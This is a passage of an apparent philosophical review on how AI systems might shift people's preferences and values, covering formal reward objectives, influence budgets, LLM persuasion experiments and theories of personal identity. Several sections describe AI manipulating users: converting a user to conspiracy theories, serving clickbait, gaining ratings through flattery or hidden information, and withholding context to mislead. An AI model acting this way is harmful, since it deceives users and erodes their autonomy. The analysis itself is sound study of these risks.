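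Shortening the AI's planning horizon doesn't reliably solve the problem. An AI that looks only one step ahead has no reason to convert Bob, because the first step brings a loss of 100 and the gains come later. But it might serve clickbait, which pleases people briefly and then makes them distrust everything it recommends.

Final reward is even more permissive, because Bob's initial objection has no effect on the score. Carroll and colleagues say that the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback resembles final reward, since people judge a response after they have read it. A model can then get higher ratings by flattering them or hiding information.

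Initial reward protects Bob only because he started out disliking conspiracy theories. If the AI had met him as a conspiracy theorist, it would try to keep him one. If he later happened to give up those theories and asked the AI to stop, it would convert him again, because the original Bob would have wanted that. Using initial reward can also lead an AI to change people. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes one. He then dislikes being a poet and scores every further step at −10, but the AI keeps encouraging him.

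Under initial reward, an AI would consider only Derek's first wish. An AI that required his agreement at each step could help him begin, because he wants to, but it would have to stop pushing once he asked it to.

Carroll and colleagues class CEV as a privileged reward, because it scores everything by one idealised set of values. They see nothing wrong with this if the chosen values lead to good behaviour, but they doubt that anyone can reliably choose such values in complicated settings.

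ParetoUD, the paper's own proposal, comes closest to giving every version of the person a veto. It allows a policy only if every version the AI could bring about rates that policy at least as highly as the AI doing nothing. Among the allowed policies, it picks one that can't be improved for one version without making things worse for another. If every version of Bob thought learning first aid was worthwhile, the AI could teach him.

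Ines's ratings show how strict this is. Before reading the letters, she rates staying at 10 and leaving at 2. Afterwards, she rates staying at 3 and leaving at 9. If the AI does nothing, she stays. If it shows her the letters and she leaves, the later Ines prefers the result but the earlier one doesn't, so ParetoUD forbids it. On these ratings, ParetoUD would forbid this even if Ines had asked for the letters, because it considers only her ratings. Her ratings could include a value for getting what she asked for, but that would have to be worth at least 8 points to her before she read the letters.

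Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks influencing people in ways they wouldn't want or is too cautious to be practical. They suspect that there is no definitive standard for the best policy when preferences change. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other in acceptable ways without one.

Carroll and colleagues also point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence look desirable. Bob could be a boy who hates piano practice (−100) but loves it once he can play (+100). Many people would then want the AI to keep influencing him. The scores don't distinguish the piano from the conspiracy theories. Some of the difference may lie in how the change happens, which is the subject of Ammann's account. In the model, Bob can object to the AI's influence only by giving its actions a low score. He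 can't separately judge the move from one cognitive state to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding such judgments. An agreement requirement would need them, because the person in state θ would have to accept the move to θ′ before the AI made it.

### A limit on each shift and a budget for the total

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, take up the model of Carroll and colleagues but think that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in practice. They consider some influence on people's preferences unavoidable and propose limiting it. One of their constraints, bounded influence, restricts how far and how fast an AI may shift what a person wants.

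Suppose we could measure Ines's attachment to the vineyard on a scale from 0 to 1. It is now 1 and would stay there without the AI. Each conversation with the AI lowers it by 0.1. If the AI may shift her attachment by at most 0.1 at a time and 0.5 in total, it reaches the total limit after the fifth conversation. Her attachment is then 0.5, and the AI may not lower it further.

This is the natural way to understand a budget, but the published formula works differently. It compares Ines's expected preferences at each moment with what they would have been under a baseline policy, such as minimal intervention, and adds up those distances:

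total influence = Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T), which must not exceed B

Here Δ(t) is the distance from the baseline at time t, T is the last moment counted and B is the budget. Ines's distances after three conversations are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which add up to 0.6, so she exceeds a budget of 0.5 at the third conversation. The limit on single shifts also applies to the distance from the baseline, so if that limit is 0.1, she exceeds it at the second conversation.

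A small change that lasts can also use up the budget. If one conversation lowers her attachment by 0.1 and it stays there, that 0.1 counts again each period, and the whole budget is gone after five. In the sixth, the AI would be in breach unless it had brought her attachment back to where it would have been. This would be an odd requirement if she was content with the change. Counting each shift once, as in the first calculation, avoids this and better matches the stated aim of limiting the speed and size of changes.

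Counted that way, the limit would give Ines time to notice what was happening and stop an AI from overturning her values in a weekend, but it wouldn't ensure that she agreed to the changes. It would allow five shifts that she hated and then block a sixth that she had asked for. The limit also depends on how distance is measured. Losing interest in one variety of grape and losing all loyalty to her grandparents might both count as 0.1. And if the limit covers a year, the AI could shift her values by another 0.5 the next year.

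Using expected preferences can also hide an AI's influence. If an AI were equally likely to make Ines much more or much less attached to a place, the two possibilities could cancel out, and the formula would show no influence.

Kanwal and Tran allow the baseline to vary, so an educational AI might be compared with a human tutor. They concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when someone's preferences are already developing harmfully, as in addiction. They also propose other constraints, including one against making people's factual errors worse and one requiring the person to endorse the result at the end. The endorsement constraint uses the person's final preferences, so by itself it would let an AI convert Bob.

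They call these constraints meta-preferences and credit the term to Franklin and colleagues, who treat meta-preferences as belonging to the person whose preferences are at stake. Kanwal and Tran leave the size of the budget as a modelling decision. If agreement is what matters, Ines should be able to set the budget herself and use all of it on one subject.

### When every self agrees and the first would not

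Suppose the AI does ask Ines before every step. In the first year she agrees to let a manager run the harvest so that she can take a course. In the second she rents out the lower field. Then she spends a winter in the port city, and after that most of the year. By the tenth year she thinks of the vineyard as a property she happens to own, and she sells it to a hotel company. She agreed to each step and was glad each time, but the sale would have horrified her when she first hired the manager.

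On the same scale, her attachment falls by 0.1 a year, from 1 to 0. Suppose that at any time she would accept a change of up to 0.3 from her current attachment and reject anything larger. Each yearly step is then acceptable to Ines when she takes it. But Ines at the start would accept nothing below 0.7, so she would reject the person she is from the fourth year onwards.

Giving the first Ines a veto would stop the drift, but it would also lock in her values, as initial reward does. Many adults would dismay their sixteen-year-old selves, but we don't usually think the sixteen-year-old should have been able to forbid the change. A budget of 0.5 doesn't help much, because it lets her attachment fall to 0.5, well past the point where the first Ines objects. Setting the budget to match what she would accept restores the veto.

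As a compromise, one could require approval from all of a person's selves from the past three years, but slow drift would still pass. If her attachment falls by 0.1 a year, it is never more than 0.3 below its level three years earlier, a change small enough for those selves to approve. A ten-year window would block this drift but allow one of 0.03 a year, which would eventually take her just as far.

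A more promising safeguard is for the AI to tell her about the whole path. Before she hires the manager, it could say that people who begin this way often end up selling. In the fourth year, it could remind her that she would once have rejected the life she now has. She might go back, or say that she has learned something since. This leaves the decision with the person she is at the time, without pretending that her earlier selves agreed. It also lets her judge the whole path as well as the next small step, though she will judge it by whatever values she has by then.

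Who chooses the steps matters a great deal. If Ines would accept any of ten next steps at each of ten stages, there are ten billion possible paths. An AI that could predict her well might search them for one that ends in the sale, then ask her permission at every stage. It might need only true facts, chosen and timed to keep her on that path. Her agreement would be real but would give her little protection. Elsa, too, may have said yes at every meeting of the cult. These cases are a good reason to prefer Ammann's requirement that the person direct the process over a requirement that she only agree to each step.

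### Christiano's small steps

In a reply to Carlsmith's worries about idealised selves, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defends extrapolating in small steps. He thinks deferring to an idealised self can be useful when people are badly placed to work out what is good, for example because they are busy competing with each other or fending off a catastrophe. We may be able to describe a version of ourselves who is free of those pressures and whom we would trust more than ourselves. That version would often be better at deciding how to idealise further.

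Even a brainwashed self may approve of the process that made it. Christiano hopes to avoid this problem by taking "little baby steps each of which ratifies the next". Nobody has to trust a mind vastly larger than their own at any step. Today's Ines has to trust only a version of herself who has slept properly and paid her debts, and that version decides whom to trust next.

This is more plausible than jumping straight to full information, and Carlsmith agreed that it was reasonable to defer to this kind of idealisation. But if the steps take place in a prediction, only the first approval can come from the real Ines, and the others come from people she might have become. The drift from the vineyard to the hotel company could happen in a prediction too, and the real Ines wouldn't be there to change her mind in the fourth year. Adding more checks doesn't obviously end the problem, since Carlsmith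 noted that each check could itself be mistaken and seem to need checking.

Christiano expects the simple version of this small-step approach to lose its value quickly, once a few steps have fixed what is most obviously broken or urgent. After that, people still face hard questions about which kinds of idealisation are best.

He also raises an objection that applies from the beginning. A person isn't a single coherent agent, and different ways of idealising them could balance their conflicting desires differently. This is easier to see with groups, where the first changes can shift the balance of power and so affect every later decision. If a village's first reform gives landowners more votes, later reforms may all pass by a proper majority and still favour the landowners.

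Something similar could happen within Ines, who loves the terraces and is also curious about research. A month away from the farm to think things over would give her curiosity time to grow while the terraces are out of sight, so it is a less neutral first step than it sounds. A month of pruning with her uncle would instead strengthen her attachment to the terraces. She might ask for a longer course after the month away, or to replant the lower field after the month of pruning, and in either case she would have agreed to every step. Letting her choose the first month is better than choosing it for her, but her two desires already favor different months.

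## What AI-supplied facts do to beliefs and values in experiments

An AI that chose everything Ines read for a year could change her views a great deal without telling her anything false. The formula for the value of information leaves this out, because it treats facts as if nobody chose them. In practice somebody supplies them, and may gain more from some facts than from others.

In several large experiments, researchers have tested how people respond to facts and arguments, often supplied by a language model. Most of the experiments measured opinions about policies, a few recorded what people did with their money, and one used a standard questionnaire about values. These measures are not interchangeable, because a person can change her mind about a tax without coming to value anything new.

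### A true fact without its context

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give a small example of what can go wrong. A forecaster has to state the probability of an event and starts at 0.1. A seller of information knows two true facts. The first alone would raise the forecaster's estimate to 0.4, but the second puts the first in context, and anyone who knew both would forecast 0.2.

If she forecasts x, she scores ln x when the event happens and ln(1 − x) when it doesn't. The scores are negative, and closer to zero is better. Suppose the seller's pay depends on how valuable the information looks to her as soon as she has seen it. The first fact alone then earns more than the two together. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh compare the gains she would make if the event happened:

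first fact alone: ln 0.4 − ln 0.1 ≈ 1.39

both facts: ln 0.2 − ln 0.1 ≈ 0.69

She doesn't yet know whether it will happen, so weighting both outcomes by her new probability is fairer. The first fact alone then looks worth 0.31 to her and the two together only 0.04, which gives the seller an even stronger reason to withhold the second.

Suppose Ines thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that her vines will die within twenty years. An AI tells her that four vineyards on the same slope have died since she was a child, and she raises her estimate to 40 per cent. It doesn't mention that all four had planted a rootstock she has never used, which would have brought her estimate down to 20 per cent. Judged by someone who knows both facts, her expected score is about −0.50 if the AI tells her both, −0.54 if it tells her neither, and −0.59 if it tells her only about the dead vineyards, so she would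 have done better to hear nothing.

Good's theorem doesn't apply here, because it assumes that she takes proper account of how each fact reached her. If she knew that the AI had been rewarded in training for changing her forecast, she could allow for what it might be leaving out. Her values haven't changed, since she still wants the vines to live, but her belief about their chances is now wrong.

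### Buying information about information

In the market that Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh start from, a language model inspects information before buying it. This doesn't solve the problem, because a model that reads only about the dead vineyards will rate the news as well worth having. Their remedy, recursive inspection, lets the model return to the market for information about that information before it decides. A rival seller can now sell the fact about the rootstock, and the model can inspect that fact in the same way, down to a fixed depth.

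The buyer must also remember what she learns. In a simpler version of the scheme, she uses each purchase only to judge the one before it and then forgets it. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh illustrate the problem with a choice between raw legumes, boiled legumes and rice. Sellers first offer the information that legumes are toxic and that rice is unhealthy. In the next round, somebody offers the information that boiling removes the toxins. If the buyer has forgotten this by dinner, she eats the rice, although boiled legumes would have been better for her. Under recursive inspection, she still knows about boiling when she chooses what to eat.

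They prove that a buyer who doesn't yet know what will be on offer can expect to do at least as well with this method as with any other that uses only information she has paid for. The proof concerns her average result after subtracting what she pays for information, so it doesn't show that she ends up with the best choice given everything on sale. The method also can't produce a fact that no seller offers, so if only one AI has read Ines's family letters, no rival can correct its summary of them.

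They suggest a related scheme for training AI systems, in which copies of one model, all with the same knowledge, take turns adding information until adding more would not raise any copy's expected reward. A human then rewards each contribution in light of all the others. This can fail when the truth takes a lot of effort to defend. In their example, an easily made true claim points to the right choice, and an easy rebuttal makes it look wrong. Answering the rebuttal takes 100 units of effort, so the first copy would do best to withhold the true claim.

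The method keeps the buyer's utilities fixed as information comes in, which is reasonable for the vines. Further rounds of inspection might also improve Ines's understanding of the letters, for instance by showing why the neighbour had borrowed the money. But the method, like the formula for the value of information, can't handle a change in how much she wants to stay. How often facts cause such changes is an empirical question.

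### Opinions about policies

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with a language model instructed to persuade them of a particular position, and then rated the statement again. Across the conditions, the model shifted opinions by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group.

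The researchers also varied the models' instructions. Telling the models to provide facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of values the listener already holds, did worse than that basic instruction. Tailoring the conversation to the individual added less than a point. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

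A language model, whose ratings the researchers validated against those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81 per cent of the claims as accurate. But accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When the researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o to use information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

One method they tested comes close to rewarding a seller for the immediate effect. They trained a second model to predict which of at least twelve possible replies would shift the person's opinion most, and the chatbot sent that reply. With open-source models, this raised the persuasive effect by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The false claims may not be what persuaded people, though, because a model told to make things up was no more persuasive than the same model given the ordinary instruction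 to use information.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares AI systems with expert persuaders, including debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters had three weeks' notice of the topics, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for cash prizes. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more. The AI remained more persuasive even after the debaters were coached with it. It lost its advantage over the coached debaters only when the researchers limited it to messages of human length, sent at human speed.

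That limit cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

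These results seem to suit the Humean reading, on which information corrects people's choices and leaves their final values alone, since the persuaders did best by piling up facts or apparent facts. But an opinion about a policy depends on both beliefs and values, and a scale from 0 to 100 can't separate them. Imagine a voter who would rate a housing policy at 80 if it lowered rents and at 20 if it didn't, and who thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that it will:

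support = 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 20 = 38

If a chatbot persuades her that the chance is 50 per cent, her support rises to 50 but her values don't change. Her support would also rise to 50 if she still put the chance at 30 per cent but came to like the policy 12 points more, regardless of whether rents fell. The researchers would record a 12-point shift in both cases. The importance of factual claims makes the first explanation more likely, but it doesn't exclude the second, because hearing many claims about families in bad housing could make someone care more about those families.

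Changes in purely factual beliefs are easier to interpret. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which chatbots talked people out of conspiracy theories, and others in which chatbots talked people into them. Someone who stops believing in a plot may be just as hostile to plotters as before. These experiments show that talking with an AI can change the beliefs people act on, for better or worse, but they don't show what it does to final values.

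### Money and meat

The 2026 paper also includes an experiment with real money. Its 2,888 participants each had a text conversation with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of eighteen professional fundraisers or, in the control group, with a partner who did not try to persuade them. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The fundraisers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for that charity. Compared with the control group, the fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude increased it by 21.3 pence.

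Claude had instructions to explain concretely what individual donations achieve. For someone who already wants to help children, that is information about means, much like telling Fred which box holds the diamond. But participants also rated Claude higher than the fundraisers on stirring their emotions, getting them to make commitments and every other method of persuasion on the questionnaire, so we can't attribute the whole effect to facts about the charity. Giving away part of a pound just received from a researcher is also a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a vineyard.

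Some of the best evidence about arguments and behaviour comes from a study that did not involve AI. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?*, studied 1,332 students in four philosophy classes at a Californian university. Roughly half the students read an article against eating meat and discussed it for fifty minutes, and the others did the same with an article on charitable giving. The meat group could also watch a video with footage from factory farms. About a week later, 43 per cent of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the charity group.

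The researchers also obtained receipts from campus restaurants for 495 of the students. Among the meat group's purchases of at least $4.99, the share containing meat fell from 52 per cent before the class to 45 per cent afterwards. In the charity group it was 52 per cent both times. The result surprised Schwitzgebel. He had predicted that the class would change students' opinions but not what they ate, because philosophy professors are much more likely than other professors to condemn eating meat but report eating it about as often.

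The study had two weaknesses. It measured opinions only after the class, and all the teaching assistants who led the discussions about meat were vegetarians. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2023), in *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, addressed both by asking for opinions before and after the class and using assistants with a variety of diets. Agreement that factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37 to 54 per cent. The share of larger purchases containing meat fell from 51 to 42 per cent among the 113 students whose receipts they could get, but stayed constant among 226 students who had not taken the classes.

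Half of the discussion groups in the second study also watched a film with graphic footage from factory farms. This was a small test of an idea important to Brandt, that people should picture the facts as vividly as possible. The film had no detectable effect on opinions. It may have reduced meat purchases further, but 113 students are too few to be confident about that.

It is hard to say what the classes changed. The article argues that the pleasure of eating meat can't justify the enormous suffering of animals on factory farms. One student might always have cared about animal suffering but not known how much of it factory farms cause. Another might have known all about factory farms and come to give animal suffering more weight. A third might have wanted to look good in front of her classmates. All three would buy less meat and might give the same survey answer, but only the second has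 clearly changed a final value.

A similar experiment by Jalil and colleagues, summarised by Schwitzgebel and colleagues, is closer to a test of facts about means. Half of the classes, which had 215 economics students in total, heard a talk about the effects of meat production on the climate and the health benefits of a vegetarian diet. Meat purchases among students who heard the talk fell from about 58 to about 54 per cent. The Humean reading explains this result well, because people who already want to be healthy need no new values to act on health advice. But the talk also covered climate change, and some students may have begun to care more about that.

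### Values on a standard questionnaire

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, measured values more directly. They used a questionnaire by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, in which people read short descriptions of a person and rate from 1 to 6 how well each one fits them. The answers give scores for broad groups of values. The researchers compared the weight people gave to personal values, such as achievement and independence, with the weight they gave to social ones, such as tradition and concern for others.

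Each of the 200 American participants wrote advice for three strangers with real dilemmas. One was an eighteen-year-old who wanted to become a personal trainer, while his stepfather wanted him to study law to preserve the family's reputation. After each piece of advice, participants filled in a different third of the questionnaire. They had no help with the first dilemma or the last. For the second, 150 discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and the other 50 read a fixed text in which an AI set out the considerations. The chatbots had instructions to help people think without recommending anything or arguing for any values.

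After the conversations, people gave more weight to personal values. Compared with the readers, their scores rose by 0.31 to 0.43 points (about 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations), depending on which of the three chatbots they used. By the end of the third dilemma, which took about six minutes, the difference had almost disappeared.

This is the only one of these AI experiments to find a shift on a scale meant for final values, and the shift lasted less than one session. Rahman and colleagues think the conversation temporarily made some values more prominent in people's minds, while their longer-term ranking of those values may have stayed the same. That fits the Humean reading, although Hume's own argument was about reasoning and has little bearing on such shifts of attention.

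The scores were also relative, so the score for concern for others fell because other ratings rose, although the concern hardly fell in absolute terms. None of the participants were deciding about their own lives. Those who talked with a chatbot also spent nearly four minutes longer on the dilemma than those who read the text, so the extra thinking might explain part of the effect.

Even a brief shift can have lasting effects if people act on it. If Ines signed a contract of sale just after such a conversation, she might lose the vineyard even if her old values returned within the hour. The finding also matters for any AI that tries to learn what people value by talking with them. Railton warned that asking people to reflect can disturb the desires being measured, and Rahman and colleagues recommend measuring people's values before the conversation or some time after it.

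Other experiments suggest that deliberate attempts to change people's value scores can have longer-lasting effects. According to Rahman and colleagues, a review of 25 such experiments found small to medium effects. In a 2014 study by Arieli, Grant and Sagiv, a thirty-minute exercise that encouraged people to care more about others had effects that were still detectable four weeks later. Teng and colleagues found that a five-minute chat with a chatbot built to shift people's moral judgments did so for two weeks, while neutral chats changed nothing. The thirty-minute exercise is better evidence of real value change, because a moral judgment about a case also depends on what people believe about it. But someone who scores higher on concern for others after the exercise may just have noticed how much she already cared.

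Rahman and colleagues report that people's ranking of their values is usually stable and changes gradually, through years of sustained experience. We can therefore learn little about ten years of reflection from an experiment that lasts an afternoon. In long studies, it can be hard to tell why people's values differ. If people who move to a city value independence more than people who stay at home, living in the city may have changed them, or they may have moved because they already valued independence. Bardi and colleagues, who studied life transitions in 2014, called these explanations socialization and self-selection.

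### Conversations outside the laboratory

Experiments show what AI can do to people who have agreed to take part for an hour or so. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary use in *Who's in Charge?*, analysing 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Both lead authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. A Claude model rated the conversations, although the team checked a sample against human judgments.

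The researchers looked for conversations in which a user handed moral judgments over to the AI, so that its values might replace the user's own. They call this "value judgment distortion potential". In severe cases, the user systematically leaves moral questions to the AI and may tell it that they trust nobody else's guidance. These cases made up between one in ten thousand and one in a thousand conversations.

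They then looked for signs that harm had happened, such as a user who regretted following the AI's advice. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent, but detected no distorted value judgments. Sharma and colleagues warn that there may still have been some, since people who regret what an AI led them to do may never come back to tell it.

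A deeper problem with using regret as evidence is that people whose values have changed may not regret the change. Looking for regret can identify people who are torn, or who changed and then changed back, but it will tend to miss the most thorough changes. Users gave above-average ratings to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. They may have really wanted guidance, but we can't take high ratings as reassurance about what the conversations did to their values.

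### How long the effects last

In several of the experiments, researchers went back to people weeks or months later.

| Outcome | At first | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Policy opinions after talking with GPT-4o (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) | Full effect | 36 to 42 per cent of the effect after one month |
| Policy opinions after talking with AI (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after five to ten months |
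| Policy opinions after talking with a human persuader (same study) | 7.3 points | 0.4 points, too small to detect |
| Donations, Claude's lead over the fundraisers (same study) | 14.7 pence | 1.4 pence after about four and a half months, too small to detect |
| Meat purchases after the talk on climate and health (Jalil and colleagues) | Down from 58 to 54 per cent | Roughly back to the starting level by the end of the year |

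The effect of the philosophy class may have lasted longer. Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students' Behavior*, an account of the first study from 2019, reports no evidence that meat purchases went back up during the two months of data. This doesn't show that moral arguments have longer-lasting effects than facts about health and climate, because two months is a much shorter test than a year, and the effect of the talk on climate and health also took months to disappear.

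We would expect changes in opinion to fade if people mostly learn facts, forget them and return to the opinions their old values support. Fading is evidence against the idea that one conversation often gives people a lasting new value, but not against brief changes in values, which would also fade. Lasting effects are no easier to interpret, because a person can remember a fact for years without changing their values.

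Most of these follow-ups also came after very little contact with the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the consequences of AI persuasion may depend on how often people talk with AI, and Rahman and colleagues do not settle whether repeated shifts would add up. An AI that advised Ines every day for ten years could renew an effect each time it began to fade.

### An experiment that would separate beliefs from values

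The example of the housing policy suggests what researchers would need to measure. Let p be the probability that a person gives to some fact. Let u₁ be her rating of an option if the fact is true, and u₀ her rating if it is false. Her overall rating is p × u₁ + (1 − p) × u₀. With a prime for each quantity after she has talked with the AI, the change in her overall rating is:

change = (p′ − p)(u₁ − u₀) + p′(u₁′ − u₁) + (1 − p′)(u₀′ − u₀)

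The first term is the part due to her changed belief, and the other two are the part due to changed ratings. Most of the experiments on opinions and behaviour measured something like the total. To separate the two parts, researchers would have to ask people for p, u₁ and u₀ before and after.

Suppose again that Ines is 90 per cent sure of the family story, and says beforehand that she would rate staying at 10 if it were true and 3 if it were false. If the letters bring her overall rating down from 9.3 to 3, the change in her belief explains the whole fall, as the Humean reading predicts.

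Suppose instead she had said that she would still rate staying at 9 if the story were false. Her overall rating would then have started at 9.9. If it also falls to 3, her changed belief accounts for only 0.9 points of the fall, and the other 6 come from a changed rating.

After she has read the letters, the researchers should also ask her how she would feel about staying if the letters were forgeries. If she has changed only her belief about the family, she should go back to 10. If she says 5, something else has changed, and the researchers could not have learned this from her overall rating, because she no longer thinks the story could be true.

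A defender of the Humean reading could reply that people are poor at predicting their own reactions. Perhaps Ines always valued the place at 3 without its story, and her 9 was a bad guess. One person's answers can't settle this, but in a large group, honest guesses should be wrong in both directions. If nearly everyone's ratings moved the same way, either the information changed their values or people tend to mispredict their reactions in the same direction.

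Comparing groups would avoid relying on those guesses. The researchers could recruit people who face a real decision about something they have cared about for years, such as whether to keep a family farm. Every group would receive the same true facts but in a different order, and a model trained to push people towards selling would choose the order for one group. The researchers would check that the groups finished with the same beliefs, then ask each person how much they wanted to keep the farm, both immediately and a year later.

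If the facts only reveal what people already valued, their order shouldn't matter, and the groups should give similar answers. If the groups share the same beliefs and still differ a year later, at least some participants have not simply discovered a value they had all along. Some participants should answer the questions about values only at the end, because asking people about their values can change their answers.

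## Whether the extrapolated person is still the original

An experiment could show how much Ines's values had changed, but not how much they can change before she becomes a different person. If an AI sells the vineyard because an extrapolated Ines wants to sell, the living Ines may object that the extrapolated Ines is someone else and has no say in the matter.

She could mean that she and the extrapolated person are two people, as she and her cousin are. Or she could accept that they are one woman at different stages, but deny that someone so unlike her has any right to speak for her now. Most theories of personal identity address the first complaint. Derek Parfit thought that identity matters less than people suppose, which makes the second complaint more important.

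### What would make her the same woman

Some theories base personal identity on the body. On what Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, calls the physical criterion, Ines remains the same person as long as enough of her brain survives to be the brain of a living person, and nobody else also has enough of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* also describes biological accounts, which base identity on the life of the whole organism. Neither kind of theory limits how much her values may change. If Ines reads the letters and sells up at eighty without regret, she is still, on either kind of theory, the woman who once refused to sell. Defenders of biological accounts often add that something other than identity may settle the moral questions.

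Other theories base personal identity on the mind. John Locke suggested that memory makes someone the same person over time. This can't be quite right, because people forget things they did. Parfit, for example, could not remember putting on his shirt that morning. Thomas Reid described a boy who stole fruit, then as a young officer remembered the theft and captured an enemy standard, and later as a general remembered the capture but not the theft. If memory alone determined identity, the general would be the same person as the officer, and the officer would be the same person as the boy, but the general would not be the same person as the boy.

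Parfit solves this with chains of direct psychological connections, of which memories are only one kind. Two stages of a life a day apart are strongly connected if they have at least half as many direct connections as hold over every day in the lives of nearly every actual person. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. The general is continuous with the boy because the officer links them, even if few direct connections remain between the two.

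On the psychological criterion, a later person is Ines if she is psychologically continuous with Ines, the continuity has the right kind of cause, and nobody else is also continuous with Ines. Parfit distinguishes three versions of the criterion. The narrow version accepts only the normal cause, the second accepts any reliable cause, and the third accepts any cause. On the narrow version, a person's character can stay continuous through a radical change if she brings the change about deliberately, or if it comes from growing older or responding naturally to experience. Radical and unwanted changes caused by tampering with her brain would break that continuity.

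Ines's response to the letters would count as normal. Yudkowsky's ideal process is less ordinary, since it begins with reaching into a person's mind and upgrading it. The changes in Parfit's example of tampering are both radical and unwanted, so the narrow version might still allow an upgrade that Ines had requested. Parfit prefers the two wider versions anyway. He compares an unusual cause of continuity to an artificial eye, which might give a blind person something just as good as sight, whether or not we call it seeing.

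An AI might even give Ines another person's memories of the port city. Parfit imagines a woman, Jane, who receives copies of some of Paul's memory traces. She seems to remember vividly how lightning struck a church tower in Venice, a city she has never visited, and Paul confirms that he saw it. Parfit calls this a quasi-memory, an apparent memory with the right kind of causal link to an experience that somebody had. Jane learns part of what it was like to be Paul without becoming him. Ines could likewise learn what a researcher's life is like and remain Ines, at least if she received only a few memories.

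The philosopher Marya Schechtman, who defends a narrative account, asks instead what makes a trait or an action someone's own. Her answer is that the person correctly incorporates it into the story she tells of her life. If Ines can say that she grew up loving the terraces, learned how her family had got them, and sold them to make amends, the sale belongs to her story. It would fit less well if she could only say that one day she stopped caring. The requirement that she do this correctly complicates the case, because her current story, in which her great-grandparents cleared the land by hand, is less accurate on that point than the one she would tell after reading the letters.

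| Theory | Living Ines after ten years of reflection | Simulated Ines beside the living one |
|---|---|---|
| Physical or biological | Same person | Someone or something else |
| Psychological, normal cause only | Same person, if her changes have normal causes | Someone or something else |
| Psychological, any cause | Same person | Continuous with Ines, but not the same individual |
| Narrative | Her new values are hers if they fit her story | Remembers the same story up to the copying |
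| Parfit on what matters | Depends on how much still connects her with Ines now | Closely connected at first, less so later |

Parfit gives identity a smaller part because of cases in which a person divides. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, two of three triplet sisters have irreversible brain damage, and a surgeon transplants half of the third sister's brain into each of them. Both survivors wake up fully continuous with the third sister. They can't both be her, since they are two people, and choosing one would be arbitrary, so neither is her. But if both were about to have painful dental work, she would have reason to dread it as she dreads her own. Parfit concludes that what fundamentally matters is connectedness, continuity or both, whatever the cause.

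Extrapolation can also divide a person. An AI might work out one Ines who reads the letters first and another who sees the city first, and the two might disagree. They can't both be identical to the living Ines, so if an extrapolated self had to be identical to her to speak for her, neither would qualify. On Parfit's view, each could be connected to her closely enough to matter. Some philosophers reply that uniqueness has a value of its own, for example because people want to be somebody's only spouse or to have a house to themselves. Two Ineses who both loved the vineyard couldn't each have it to herself.

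### Twenty small steps

Strong connectedness can hold between each day and the next without holding between the first day and the last. Parfit was strongly connected to himself the day before, and so on back through each earlier day, but he had few memories of his life twenty years earlier. He was still the same person, so identity cannot consist in strong connectedness.

A crude calculation shows how quickly the ends of a chain can separate. Suppose Ines has ten values of equal weight, and at each step of an extrapolation she loses one and gains another. Each Ines shares nine of her ten values with the next. If chance decides which value goes, the expected share of the original values still present after n steps is 0.9ⁿ:

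after 7 steps: 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48

after 20 steps: 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

By the seventh step, fewer than half of the values remain on average, and by the twentieth, about 12 per cent. But the result depends heavily on which values are lost.

| Value she loses at each step | Original values left after twenty steps |
|---|---|
| The one she acquired most recently | 9 of 10 |
| Any except three core values, at random | About 3.3 of 10 |
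| Any of the ten, at random | About 1.2 of 10 |
| The one she has held longest | None |

In all four rows, consecutive stages of Ines are equally alike, so an AI that compared each stage only with the one before could not tell whether it was refining Ines or replacing her. It would also have to compare the latest stage with the original Ines.

Values aren't all that connects a person to her earlier self. After twenty steps, Ines may have only one of her original ten values left and still remember her father's funeral, speak with the valley's accent and know how to prune. Real lives can also follow the pattern in the third row, and we don't usually say that a woman of sixty has replaced the person she was at twenty.

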